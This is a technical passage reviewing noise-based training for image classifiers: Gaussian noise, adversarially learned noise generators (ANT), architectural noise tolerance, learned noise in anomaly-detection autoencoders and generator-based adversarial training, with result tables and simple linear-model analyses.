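| Accuracy of a ResNet-50 (%) | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
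|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Gaussian noise, five levels from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, one level of 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

Without the noise corruptions, a single level of 0.5 gained 4.8 points, at a cost of 0.2 points on clean images.

The network with five levels was trained on the exact levels of Gaussian noise used in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy on the three noise corruptions works out to about 65%, compared with about 59% for the network trained at 0.5 and 27% for ordinary training. Matching the test noise therefore improved the headline score, but on the other corruptions the network was 1.9 points worse than the one trained with the stronger noise of 0.5.

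The training noise did not have to be Gaussian. Training on speckle noise, which varies with the brightness of each pixel and isn't among the 15 test corruptions, gave 46.4% on ImageNet-C. Tolerance also carried over from one noise to another, unlike in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. For each test image, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise until the network made a mistake. Training on Gaussian noise at 0.5 raised the median L2 size of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake from 39.0 to 74.8. For uniform noise, which the network had never trained on, the median rose from 39.1 to 74.9. These sizes correspond to standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.19.

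The sweep shows that the noise level matters, but it cannot explain all of the difference from earlier work. Ford and colleagues used another architecture, trained from scratch, drew a different noise level for each image and had no separate clean half. Rusak and colleagues changed all four at once. The clean half plausibly explains why clean accuracy barely changed, since the network continues to train on clean images. However, faint features that work on clean images also still reduce the loss on that half. The network could therefore be accurate on both clean and noisy images and still use such features whenever they are visible.

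### Tolerance from the design of the network

The 2020 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because later networks tolerate far more noise. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained vision models on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.44. One vision transformer scored 86.7% on clean images and still reached 77.5% with the noise. To find which design choices account for differences in noise tolerance, they ranked the models by accuracy with and without noise and compared pairs that differed in one respect.

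They recommend larger filters or patches in the first layer, smaller input images, average pooling instead of max pooling, and transformers trained on labels instead of CLIP's image encoders. They attribute the benefit of larger filters or patches and of average pooling to averaging. The average of a $k$-by-$k$ square of noisy values has $1/k^2$ of the noise variance of a single value, so doubling the width cuts the variance to a quarter. This applies to a learned filter only if the filter smooths the image in a similar way.

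The evidence for larger patches is weaker than the rankings suggest, as four versions of one vision transformer show.

| Patch width / image width (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) | Rank, clean to noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 224 | 79.2 | 62.2 | 862 to 487 |
| 32 / 224 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 1,075 to 569 |
| 16 / 384 | 81.1 | 60.2 | 676 to 524 |
| 32 / 384 | 78.8 | 59.7 | 893 to 539 |

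The second model climbed the most places, 506, but had the lowest accuracy with noise. Its accuracy fell by 16.5 points, almost as much as the first model's 16.9, so most of its advantage in rank came from starting near the bottom. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment, in which they trained ResNet-50 networks on five smaller datasets. Larger first-layer filters and smaller images raised accuracy under noise in that experiment.

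Pooling replaces a small window of values with one number. When four equal values each carry noise of variance 1, the mean squared error is 0.25 for their average and about 1.55 for their maximum, because the maximum tends to be the value that the noise raised most. Replacing max pooling with average pooling in a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on noisy test images from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for birds.

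Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's sensitivity to noise to its preprocessing, which subtracts a constant from each colour value and divides by another. CLIP divides by about 0.26, while many transformers trained on labels divide by 0.5. The smaller divisor magnifies a perturbation up to 1.91 times as much. Changing the constants during fine-tuning raised one CLIP model's accuracy on noisy pet photographs from 54.0% to 75.6%.

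The effect is large, but the proposed reason is incomplete. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies the photograph as much as the noise, so the ratio between them stays the same. In addition, a transformer trained on labels scored 88.2% with CLIP's constants and 89.2% with its usual ones, so the constants cannot explain the whole difference between the two kinds of model.

A network's design may also affect which faint patterns it can learn. Averaging a 2-by-2 window cancels a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel, because the window contains two values of +4 and two of −4. A network that averaged its input this way could not use the checkerboard, though coarser patterns would remain. Kim and colleagues added noise only at test time and did not look at patterns linked to the label.

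## A generator of local noise trained against the classifier

Rusak and colleagues tuned only the strength of their Gaussian noise and kept its bell-curve shape. A network that tolerates such noise might still fail on noise of the same strength but a different shape. Their second method, Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), fixes the strength and uses a generator to learn the shape.

### From random numbers to a noisy image

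For each image, the computer draws one Gaussian random number for every colour value, 150,528 in all. These numbers pass through four convolutional layers with 1-by-1 kernels, which compute each output from a single pixel of their input. The generator applies the same function at every pixel, turning that pixel's three random numbers into noise for its red, green and blue values. The noise can be correlated across a pixel's three colours, but it is independent between pixels because each pixel has its own random numbers.

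Each of the first three layers has 20 outputs per pixel and is followed by a ReLU. The whole generator has 983 weights, compared with about 25.6 million in a ResNet-50.

A residual connection adds the original random numbers to the output of the generator's last layer. Rusak and colleagues start the generator's weights near zero, so at first it outputs the random numbers almost unchanged, as Gaussian noise. ANT therefore starts from the fixed-noise method and departs from it only as far as doing so raises the classifier's loss.

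The computer then multiplies the noise by a factor, adds it to the image and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Clipping makes the noise smaller, so the computer chooses the factor that gives the noise an L2 size of exactly 135 after clipping. This is the average size of clipped Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without this constraint, the generator could raise the loss just by making the noise stronger. Rusak and colleagues also tried increasing the size as the classifier's accuracy grew, but this didn't improve the results.

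The generator takes only random numbers as input, not the image, so it learns one noise distribution for the whole dataset and cannot, for instance, concentrate noise on a cat's ears. The image affects only the scaling, the clipping and the loss.

### Training the two networks

With the generator $g_\phi$, its random numbers $z$, the scaling factor $\gamma$ and the clipping written out, the min-max objective of ANT becomes

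$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{clip}(x+\gamma\,g_\phi(z)),\ y\big)\Big].$$

Training needs samples of the noise but no formula for its distribution. Gradients can pass from the loss through the noisy image to the generator's weights $\phi$. The method alternates between steps that change $\phi$ to raise the loss and steps that change the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower it.

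Rusak and colleagues again started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 80 passes through the data. Half of each batch was still clean, 30% had noise from the current generator and 20% from earlier generators, whose weights they had saved at regular intervals. In a batch of 70 images, that makes 35, 21 and 14.

Training on clean images maintains the classifier's accuracy on undamaged photographs. Training on noise from earlier generators keeps it from forgetting that noise while it learns to handle the latest. Otherwise the generator could return to a distribution that had worked before, and the two networks could repeat the same cycle without improving.

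The generator can also get stuck, because gradient steps change its distribution gradually. It may reach a point where every small change lowers the classifier's loss, even though a very different distribution would raise it. Rusak and colleagues therefore replaced the generator three times per pass with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier, which amounts to about 240 generators over 80 passes. They plotted some of the resulting distributions, which differed, so the classifier was trained on varied noise. They call the restarts crucial but give no score for training without them.

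### When the shape of the noise matters

The linear model with squared loss, in which fixed noise acts as a penalty on large weights, also shows how little there may be to gain from reshaping independent noise. If the noise values on a greyscale image have a mean $m$ as well as a variance $s^2$, the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]=\Big(w\cdot x+m\textstyle\sum_j w_j-y\Big)^2+s^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

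The loss depends on the distribution only through its mean and variance, so Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a coin flip between $+s$ and $-s$ all have the same effect if they have the same mean and variance. Since the size of the noise is fixed, so is $m^2+s^2$ (ignoring clipping), and the generator can only divide this total between a shift in brightness and random variation.

In a colour image, the correlation between the noise in the three colours at a pixel also matters. A model that relies on brightness adds the colours up. The sum of three noise values, each with variance $s^2$, has variance $3s^2$ if they are independent and $9s^2$ if they are identical. Using the same noise in all three colours therefore has the same effect on this model as making independent noise $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times as large.

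The shape of the noise distribution can provide a further gain only if the network is nonlinear. Suppose a network makes an error whenever the noise in a single number is at least $2s$. Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ causes an error 2.3% of the time. Noise that equals $2s$ one time in five and $-s/2$ otherwise has the same mean and variance, but causes an error 20% of the time.

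However, networks usually combine many pixels, and the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. If the network averages 49 pixels and makes an error when the result is at least two standard deviations above zero, the error rate for the second kind of noise falls from 20% to under 3%. The shape of the noise distribution can still matter if the noise consists of rare but very large values, because these average out more slowly.

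### How much noise the network tolerates

The table compares the median L2 size of noise needed to make each network err. For adversarial noise, Rusak and colleagues first trained four new generators against the finished network.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, one level of 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
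| Gaussian noise, five levels from 0.08 to 0.38 | 130.1 | 130.7 | 24.0 |
| ANT | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Gaussian and uniform noise give nearly identical results for every network, as the linear model would predict. Adversarial noise causes mistakes in the ordinary network at 40% of the size that Gaussian or uniform noise needs. A shift in brightness, correlated colours and the shape of the distribution could all contribute to this difference, and the measurements do not separate their effects.

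ANT triples the tolerance to adversarial noise compared with training on one level of Gaussian noise. A noise size of 95.4 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.25 in each colour value. For Gaussian noise, ANT reaches 136.7 and training on one level reaches 74.8, but most of that gain doesn't require the generator, because training on five levels of fixed Gaussian noise reaches 130.1. The network trained on one level probably does worse because it saw clean images and strong noise but nothing in between.

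ANT's clear advantage is therefore its tolerance to noise shaped by a generator, but this tolerance does not extend far beyond such noise. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), networks trained with ANT had 0% to 16% accuracy under standard attacks that compute a perturbation for each image.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-C

On common corruptions, learned noise adds little to what well-tuned Gaussian noise achieves.

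| Accuracy of a ResNet-50 (%) | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, one level of 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT with 1-by-1 kernels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| The same, without earlier generators | 75.7 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| ANT with one layer of 3-by-3 kernels | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

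On the full benchmark, ANT with 1-by-1 kernels is 1.7 points better than fixed Gaussian noise, and about 1.2 of those points come from the three noise corruptions. On the other corruptions, ANT is 0.6 points better than Gaussian noise with 1-by-1 kernels and 0.1 points worse with 3-by-3 kernels.

The average gain is small, but accuracy changes more on some corruptions. Compared with Gaussian noise, ANT with 1-by-1 kernels raises accuracy by about 4 points at low contrast and 2 points each for frost and changed brightness. It lowers accuracy by about 2 points on zoom blur and 1 point each on glass blur and elastic distortion.

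Rusak and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the generator, which tests whether the shape of the noise matters.

| Layers in the generator | Weights | Clean images (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Without noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 143 | 75.5 | 50.8 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 563 | 75.3 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 983 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 1,403 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 47.0 |

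A single layer can only add, subtract and rescale the random numbers and shift the result by a constant. Its noise before clipping is therefore always Gaussian, though training can adjust the mean and the correlation between colours. These adjustments cover everything that would affect a linear model, yet the classifier does no better than with fixed Gaussian noise. Adding a second layer allows non-Gaussian noise and raises accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.3 points. This suggests that the generator's benefit on the full benchmark comes from non-Gaussian noise, and so from the classifier's nonlinearity.

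Without the noise corruptions, the generator's advantage is less clear. Generators with two to five layers score between 47.0% and 47.7%, with no steady trend, and fixed Gaussian noise scores 47.1%. The 0.6-point gain compares the best of these generators with fixed Gaussian noise. The table gives one result for each depth, so a difference this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

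Without the earlier generators, ANT loses 2.2 points on ImageNet-C and does slightly worse than fixed Gaussian noise. Accuracy on the three noise corruptions falls from about 65% to 58%, the same as with Gaussian noise. The current generator's noise alone therefore gives no advantage over Gaussian noise, and the benefit seems to depend on training with a variety of noise distributions.

The generator's contribution appears equally modest in other tests. With ANT, a DenseNet-121, another standard network, improved from 42.1% to 50.3% on ImageNet-C, and from 44.0% to 46.8% when the noise corruptions were excluded. Rusak and colleagues don't report results for fixed Gaussian noise on this network, so the improvement can't be attributed to learning the noise. On MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the handwritten digits, ordinary training scored 86.9%, while training with either Gaussian noise or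 ANT scored 92.4%.

AugMix, an augmentation method by Hendrycks and colleagues that blends several randomly edited copies of an image, scores 2.7 points higher than ANT on corruptions other than noise. Most of the lead comes from motion blur (54% against 43%) and zoom blur (49% against 40%). Blur removes fine detail, and adding noise to sharp photographs gives a network little practice at recognising objects without that detail. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of AugMix's edits, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images that look like JPEG damage. This overlap cannot explain the lead, because AugMix scores lower than ANT on the JPEG corruption (60% against 62%).

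### Correlated noise and snow

Noise drawn independently for each pixel imitates snow and rain poorly, because they cover neighbouring pixels together. In the second version of ANT, Rusak and colleagues replaced the 1-by-1 kernels in one layer with 3-by-3 kernels, so each noise value depends on the random numbers in a window of nine pixels. Neighbouring windows overlap, which lets the generator produce small clumps and streaks.

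Clumped noise is harder for a network to average out, because averaging neighbouring pixels does not reduce noise they share. Rusak and colleagues reduced the L2 size of this noise from 135 to 70, which kept the training loss about the same as with 1-by-1 kernels.

Accuracy on snow was 33% after ordinary training, 35% with Gaussian noise, 36% with 1-by-1 kernels and 39% with 3-by-3 kernels. Rusak and colleagues attribute the improvement to learned patterns that look like snow. This is plausible, because switching from 1-by-1 to 3-by-3 kernels raised accuracy more on snow than on any other corruption.

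The larger kernels lowered accuracy on all four types of blur, by 1 to 3 points compared with the 1-by-1 version. This may be because their noise was smaller. The network trained on five levels of weaker Gaussian noise also did worse on blur than the one trained at 0.5. The loss on blur from the larger kernels cancels the gain on snow, so the 3-by-3 version does no better than fixed noise on average.

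### Adding stylised images

The best scores came from combining ANT with stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the style of random paintings. Repainting changes the texture but keeps the shapes, so a network trained on such images has to rely more on shape. Each batch contained 25% clean images, 30% stylised images and 45% images with generated noise.

| Accuracy of a ResNet-50 (%) | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Without noise corruptions |
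|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised and ordinary images, no noise | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| ANT with 1-by-1 kernels and stylised images | 74.9 | 52.2 | 49.2 |
| ANT with 3-by-3 kernels and stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

When training includes stylised images, fixed noise again does almost as well as the generator. Rusak and colleagues list the accuracy on each corruption for a network trained on stylised images and fixed Gaussian noise. These accuracies average about 51.7% on ImageNet-C and 50.5% without the noise corruptions. Accuracy on snow is 48%, the same as for the 3-by-3 generator with stylised images. The generator's advantage in this setting is therefore almost entirely on the noise corruptions.

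### What local noise leaves visible

These scores don't measure whether ANT prevents a network from using a faint pattern that predicts the label, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it does.

The alternating average that reveals the checkerboard is 4 on the cat pictures, and independent noise of size 135 typically shifts it by only about 0.23. Even if the generator gives all three colours the same noise, the typical shift is only 0.4. The shape of the noise distribution doesn't affect these figures, because the variance of a weighted sum depends only on the variances and correlations of its terms.

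The 3-by-3 generator can produce small pieces of checkerboard, but they do not line up across the image. At a size of 70, its noise shifts the average by at most about 0.6 in a typical draw. In each case, the pattern remains much stronger than the noise.

Clipping weakens the pattern because it erases the checkerboard wherever the noise pushes a value to 0 or 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 does this to between a third and a half of the values, which leaves an average of 2 or more. As with fixed noise, the classifier can still lower its loss on the clean half of each batch by using the pattern.

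### Noise against copying in anomaly detection

Generators trained in this way are also useful in anomaly detection. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. To find faulty products, engineers can train one only on pictures of good products and then look for pictures that it reconstructs badly. But an autoencoder may learn to copy its input, and then it reproduces scratches as accurately as everything else. A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy image and has to reconstruct the clean one, so copying the input also copies the noise and raises the loss.

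A simple linear model shows how this can help. Suppose normal images vary along some direction with variance $\lambda$, the noise has variance $s^2$ in that direction, and the network multiplies its noisy input by a factor $a$. The expected error is

$$(a-1)^2\lambda+a^2s^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad a=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s^2}.$$

Without noise, the best factor is 1, so the network copies its input. With $s=0.5$, the best factor is 0.8 in directions where normal images vary a lot ($\lambda=1$) and about 0.04 in directions where they hardly vary ($\lambda=0.01$). A scratch on a smooth surface lies mostly in directions where normal images hardly vary, so the network leaves it out of the reconstruction, and it shows up in the difference between the picture and the reconstruction.

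*The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) uses fixed types of noise instead of a learned generator. It trains networks to remove Gaussian noise, coarse noise, or Simplex noise (a smoothly varying random texture) from healthy medical images. At test time, a large reconstruction error indicates an anomaly.

*Robust Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection via Adversarially Learned Continuous Noise Corruption* (Barker, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2023) replaces fixed noise with a trained generator. The generator turns 256 random numbers into a noise image $n$ with values between 0 and 1. Like the generator in ANT, it does not take the picture as input. But it has nearly nine million weights and can produce global noise, with patterns that span the whole image.

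The autoencoder receives the blend $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)n$, where $\alpha$ is drawn at random between 0.2 and 0.9 at each step. The generator's weights change first, to raise the reconstruction error, and then the autoencoder's change to lower it. Barker and colleagues say that the random $\alpha$ keeps the generator from finding noise that cancels the picture completely. That risk seems small, because such noise would have to differ from picture to picture. The random $\alpha$ also varies the strength of the noise, which may be more useful.

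They tested the method by treating one class of a dataset as abnormal and training on the other nine. The score is the AUC for ranking abnormal images above normal ones.

| AUC, averaged over ten choices of abnormal class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| With learned noise | 0.89 | 0.67 |

These gains are far larger than those of ANT over Gaussian noise, but the comparison is less strict. Barker and colleagues list only one strength of Gaussian noise, and Rusak and colleagues show how much the strength can matter. The learned noise, unlike Gaussian noise, also has large-scale structure and varies in strength. A network can remove independent noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but it can't remove a pattern that covers the whole image that way. Comparing the learned noise with a fixed but coarse noise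 would better test whether the noise has to be learned.

On MNIST and on photographs of plant leaves, Barker and colleagues observed that the learned noise came to resemble the shapes in the data. The linear model predicts this. With the best factor $a$, the remaining error in each direction is $\lambda s^2/(\lambda+s^2)$. If the total variance of the noise is fixed, the sum of these errors is largest when $s^2$ is proportional to $\lambda$, so the most harmful noise varies in the same directions and proportions as normal images.

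But $a$ is then the same in every direction, so a linear network would shrink defects no more than anything else. The advantage of learned noise over fixed noise must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity, as in ANT. For instance, a nonlinear network can learn which combinations of strokes form a digit.

Barker and colleagues also tested directly for copying by giving a picture of a hazelnut to networks trained only on cables. Skip-GANomaly, an earlier anomaly detector, reproduced the hazelnut, whereas the autoencoder trained with learned noise produced something closer to a cable. The paper shows only two such examples.

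On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial products and surfaces, the method's AUC is 0.78 in the abstract but 0.83 in the results table. This discrepancy affects whether the method beats Skip-GANomaly, which scores 0.80. The table is probably right, because the scores for the 15 categories average 0.83. On the plant leaves, the two methods tie at 0.77.

Liu and Wang (2023), in *Mixed-Attention Auto Encoder for Multi-Class Industrial Anomaly Detection*, add noise to embeddings instead of pixels. A network pretrained on ImageNet turns each photograph into a grid of embeddings, and an autoencoder learns to reconstruct them. Their generator is just a table $W$ with one weight for each position and each number in the embedding. It multiplies every weight by a fresh Gaussian random number and an overall strength $A$:

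$$\delta=A\,W\odot z,\qquad \min_W\ \big(-0.6\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\|W\|_2\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The first term raises the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the noise from growing without limit. The noise always has a Gaussian shape, and training decides only how strong it is at each place. This can matter even to a linear model, because noise does more harm where the model's weights are large. ANT has no such choice, since it uses the same distribution at every pixel.

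Liu and Wang trained a single model for all 15 categories of MVTec-AD. Adding the noise generator to a basic version of the model raised the AUC for detecting faulty products from 0.760 to 0.923, and the AUC for locating the faulty pixels from 0.884 to 0.952. With two further design changes, the scores were 0.972 and 0.969. This comparison of learned noise with no noise shows that noise helps this autoencoder a great deal, but not that the noise strengths have to be learned.

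## Generators that use the whole image or the whole dataset

Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel hardly disturbs the checkerboard on the cat pictures, because it averages out over the image. A generator that can produce patterns across the whole image can line up thousands of small changes with the checkerboard, so that they add up and overwhelm it.

How well this works depends on the information available to the generator. Suppose the generator is allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8. The alternating average that reveals the checkerboard is 4 on cat pictures, which carry the pattern, and 0 on the others. A generator that can recognise cats can reverse the pattern, as a per-image attacker can, by subtracting 8 from this average on cat pictures and adding 8 on the others. If the classifier then reverses how it uses the pattern, the generator can reverse the noise, so the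 classifier does best by ignoring the pattern.

A generator that adds one fixed pattern to every picture shifts both averages by the same amount, so the difference of 4 remains and the classifier only has to move its threshold. But if the generator adds a random multiple of the checkerboard, between −8 and 8, the average falls between −4 and 12 on pictures with the checkerboard and between −8 and 8 on the others. If half the pictures have the checkerboard, these ranges overlap enough that the average identifies the right group only 62.5% of the time.

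Global noise could therefore keep a classifier from using a label-linked pattern if the noise either depends on the image or varies a lot. The experiments with such generators measured accuracy, mostly under attack, and did not plant a pattern to test this.

### A generator that reads the image

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a classifier together with a generator $G_\phi$ that takes an image and returns noise for it:

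$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,L\big(\theta,\ x_i+\epsilon\,G_\phi(x_i),\ y_i\big)\Big].$$

The generator's last layer keeps every output between −1 and 1, so the noise has an L-infinity norm of at most $\epsilon$. With $\lambda=1$, clean and noisy images are weighted equally.

This attacker is weaker than projected gradient descent, because the generator uses one set of weights for all images and doesn't receive the classifier's gradient for the image it is perturbing. Wang and Yu consider this closer to a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights, than to a white-box attack, in which it does.

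Two networks that pull the same loss in opposite directions can circle around a solution without reaching it. Take the loss $F=\theta\phi$, with a single weight for each network. The solution is zero for both, but if both take gradient steps of size 0.1, their squared distance from it grows by 1% per step. Wang and Yu therefore train the classifier on

$$F(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\|_2^2.$$

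The added term is large where a small change to the generator would raise the loss steeply. In the example, it equals $\gamma\theta^2/2$, and with $\gamma=0.5$ the squared distance shrinks by about 4% per step. The classifiers also tended to overpower the generator, so the generator took five gradient steps on each batch for each classifier step.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The one-step attack changes every pixel value by the full limit, here about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, in whichever direction raises the loss. The other attacks use ten steps of projected gradient descent.

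| Accuracy (%) | Clean images | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps, computed on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.6 | 57.3 | 1.3 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial training | 75.3 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 74.2 |
| Training with the generator | 91.1 | 72.8 | 44.3 | 79.5 |

Training with the generator barely lowers clean accuracy. In these figures, it also beats adversarial training under the ten-step attack, although the paper's text describes adversarial training as the best there. On MNIST, adversarial training does better, with 92.9% against 87.1% for the generator.

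The white-box results probably overstate the robustness. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the network trained with the generator has 91.5% accuracy under the one-step attack but 38.0% under the ten-step attack. Given that drop, a longer or better attack may lower accuracy further, and Wang and Yu did not test one.

### Does the generator need to see the image?

Wang and Yu also tried generators that receive only the label or only random numbers. A label-only generator amounts to ten fixed patterns, one for each class. They first trained each generator against an ordinary classifier with fixed weights, which measures the generator's strength as an attacker. Then they trained each generator jointly with a new classifier and attacked that classifier with projected gradient descent.

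| Input to the generator | Fixed classifier under the generator's noise (%) | Jointly trained classifier, clean images (%) | Jointly trained classifier, ten-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, wide generator | 6.1 | 89.1 | 33.4 |
| Image, narrow generator | 31.1 | 88.7 | 33.6 |
| Label | 11.2 | 88.7 | 37.7 |
| Random numbers | 45.3 | 89.7 | 35.2 |

The generators differ greatly as attackers but produce classifiers of about the same quality. The two generators that do not see the image produce slightly better classifiers. Training with a generator that sees the image reached 44.3% in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, so something other than the generator's input made a larger difference. Wang and Yu conclude that step sizes and the number of steps seem to matter more than the generator's design. They suggest that the jointly trained classifiers are alike because the generators have similar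 final layers.

It may also be that no generator kept up with the changing classifier well enough to use the information it had. The generator with random inputs may also have collapsed to nearly one pattern, which a classifier can adjust to, because its objective doesn't reward variety.

The generator that receives labels has the opposite risk, that its noise could reveal the label to the classifier, as the class patterns of Huang and colleagues can. Joint training counters this by moving the generator's weights away from any pattern that the classifier uses to predict the label correctly. The clean accuracy of 88.7% shows that the classifier did not depend on the patterns. As with planted patterns, it doesn't rule out that the classifier used them when they were present.

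### Universal patterns with variety

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, explicitly rewarded a generator of universal patterns for variety. The generator turns ten random numbers into a pattern for a whole ImageNet picture, with each value limited to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The classifier under attack is already trained and stays fixed.

One term of the generator's loss is $-\log(1-q_c)$, where $q_c$ is the probability that the classifier still gives its original prediction $c$ after the noise is applied. Lowering this term makes the prediction change. The other term compares the classifier's outputs for the same image with two different noise patterns, and decreases as those outputs become less alike.

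The two parts trade off against each other. Mopuri and colleagues tested different weights on variety with a ResNet-50 and counted how many labels made up 95% of its predictions on noisy images.

| Weight on variety | Predictions changed (%) | Labels that cover 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0 | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3 | 348 |

At a weight of 1, the patterns changed between 78% and 96% of predictions on seven networks. Six of these networks were also tested with the earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which computes one pattern at a time. The generator did slightly worse than that method on VGG-16 (77.6% against 78.3%) and better on the other five, by up to 11 points. A single generator trained against all seven networks at once still changed 80% of predictions on average, so the networks share many directions in which a fixed pattern changes their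 predictions.

However, this variety is in the classifier's outputs, not directly in the patterns. Two patterns could lead to different labels while both leaving a checkerboard readable. Mopuri and colleagues propose using the generator to train more robust classifiers, because it produces new patterns almost instantly, but they did not do so. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and Yu's jointly trained generator with random inputs, but they tested the resulting classifier only against perturbations computed for single images, which are a different threat.

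### Templates that lower the loss

*Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness* (Panda and Roy, 2019) adjusts noise to lower the classifier's loss instead of raising it. Huang and colleagues did the same, but Panda and Roy's networks still classify clean images well.

They use 64 noise templates, each the size of an image, and batches of 64 images. The first template multiplies the first image of every batch, the second template the second image, and so on. After each batch, one gradient step changes both the weights and the templates $n_k$ so as to lower the loss:

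$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L,\qquad n_k\leftarrow n_k-\eta'\,\nabla_{n_k}L(\theta,\ x_k\odot n_k,\ y_k).$$

The values in the templates start at random between 0.8 and 1. At test time, the average of the 64 templates multiplies every image.

Unlike the noise in unlearnable examples, a template is applied to a different image in every batch. If the images are in random order, the position in the batch is unrelated to the label, so a template can lower the loss only by making images in general easier to classify. The CIFAR-10 templates have coloured blobs on a dark background, so they act partly as a mask that dims the areas where objects seldom appear. Clean accuracy was 87.1% when the templates were multiplied with the images and 78.1% when they were added, compared with 88.8% for ordinary training.

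The templates defend mainly against attacks computed on another network. A ResNet-18 trained with them kept 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after seven steps of such an attack, with changes of up to 8 to each pixel value, compared with 16.2% after ordinary training. After twenty steps, its accuracy fell to 37.0%. In a white-box attack, accuracy was only 8.8% after seven steps and below 5% after twenty. Panda and Roy accept that the method alone is not a strong defence.

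Adding the templates to adversarial training raised accuracy under a twenty-step white-box attack from 57.3% to 59.2%. Panda and Roy report larger gains for bigger perturbations, but the seven-step results should be read cautiously. Each step changes a pixel value by 2, so the attack can move it at most 14 from its starting point, even when the stated limit is 32. At that limit, adversarial training with the templates scores 57% after seven steps and 30.1% after twenty. Without the templates, it scores 28% after twenty steps, so the gain is still only about 2 points.

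*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* also uses noise to help the classifier. Adversarial training against one type of perturbation, such as those with limited L-infinity size, often gives little protection against other types. The paper trains a generator to produce noise for each image that, once the classifier has learned from it, helps the classifier withstand several types of attack. The classifier also learns to make consistent predictions for clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image. Feng and colleagues also chose noise for its effect on training, but they did so to make the finished classifier worse.

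### Noise in the hidden layers

You, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Layer*, add noise to the outputs of hidden layers as well as to pixels. They do not train a generator. For a layer with output $h$, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $h$ and add

$$r\,s(h)\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty},$$

where $s(h)$ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs and $r$ is a random number between 0 and a limit $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.03$, no output changes by more than 3% of that standard deviation. The noise is present only during training.

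They also reversed the sign of $\epsilon$, which turns the noise into noise that lowers the loss.

| Test error (%) | No noise | Gaussian noise | Noise that raises the loss | Noise that lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 27.3 | 97.5 |

With loss-lowering noise, the VGG-16 still reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set. It seems to have learned the noise as a feature, although the noise was inside the network instead of in the pixels. You et al. found that gradients from images of the same class resemble each other. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.77 for two images of a zero, and between −0.13 and 0.09 for a zero and another digit. Noise computed from these gradients therefore has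 a direction that identifies the class. The network can use this direction to predict the label during training, but not at test time, when there is no noise.

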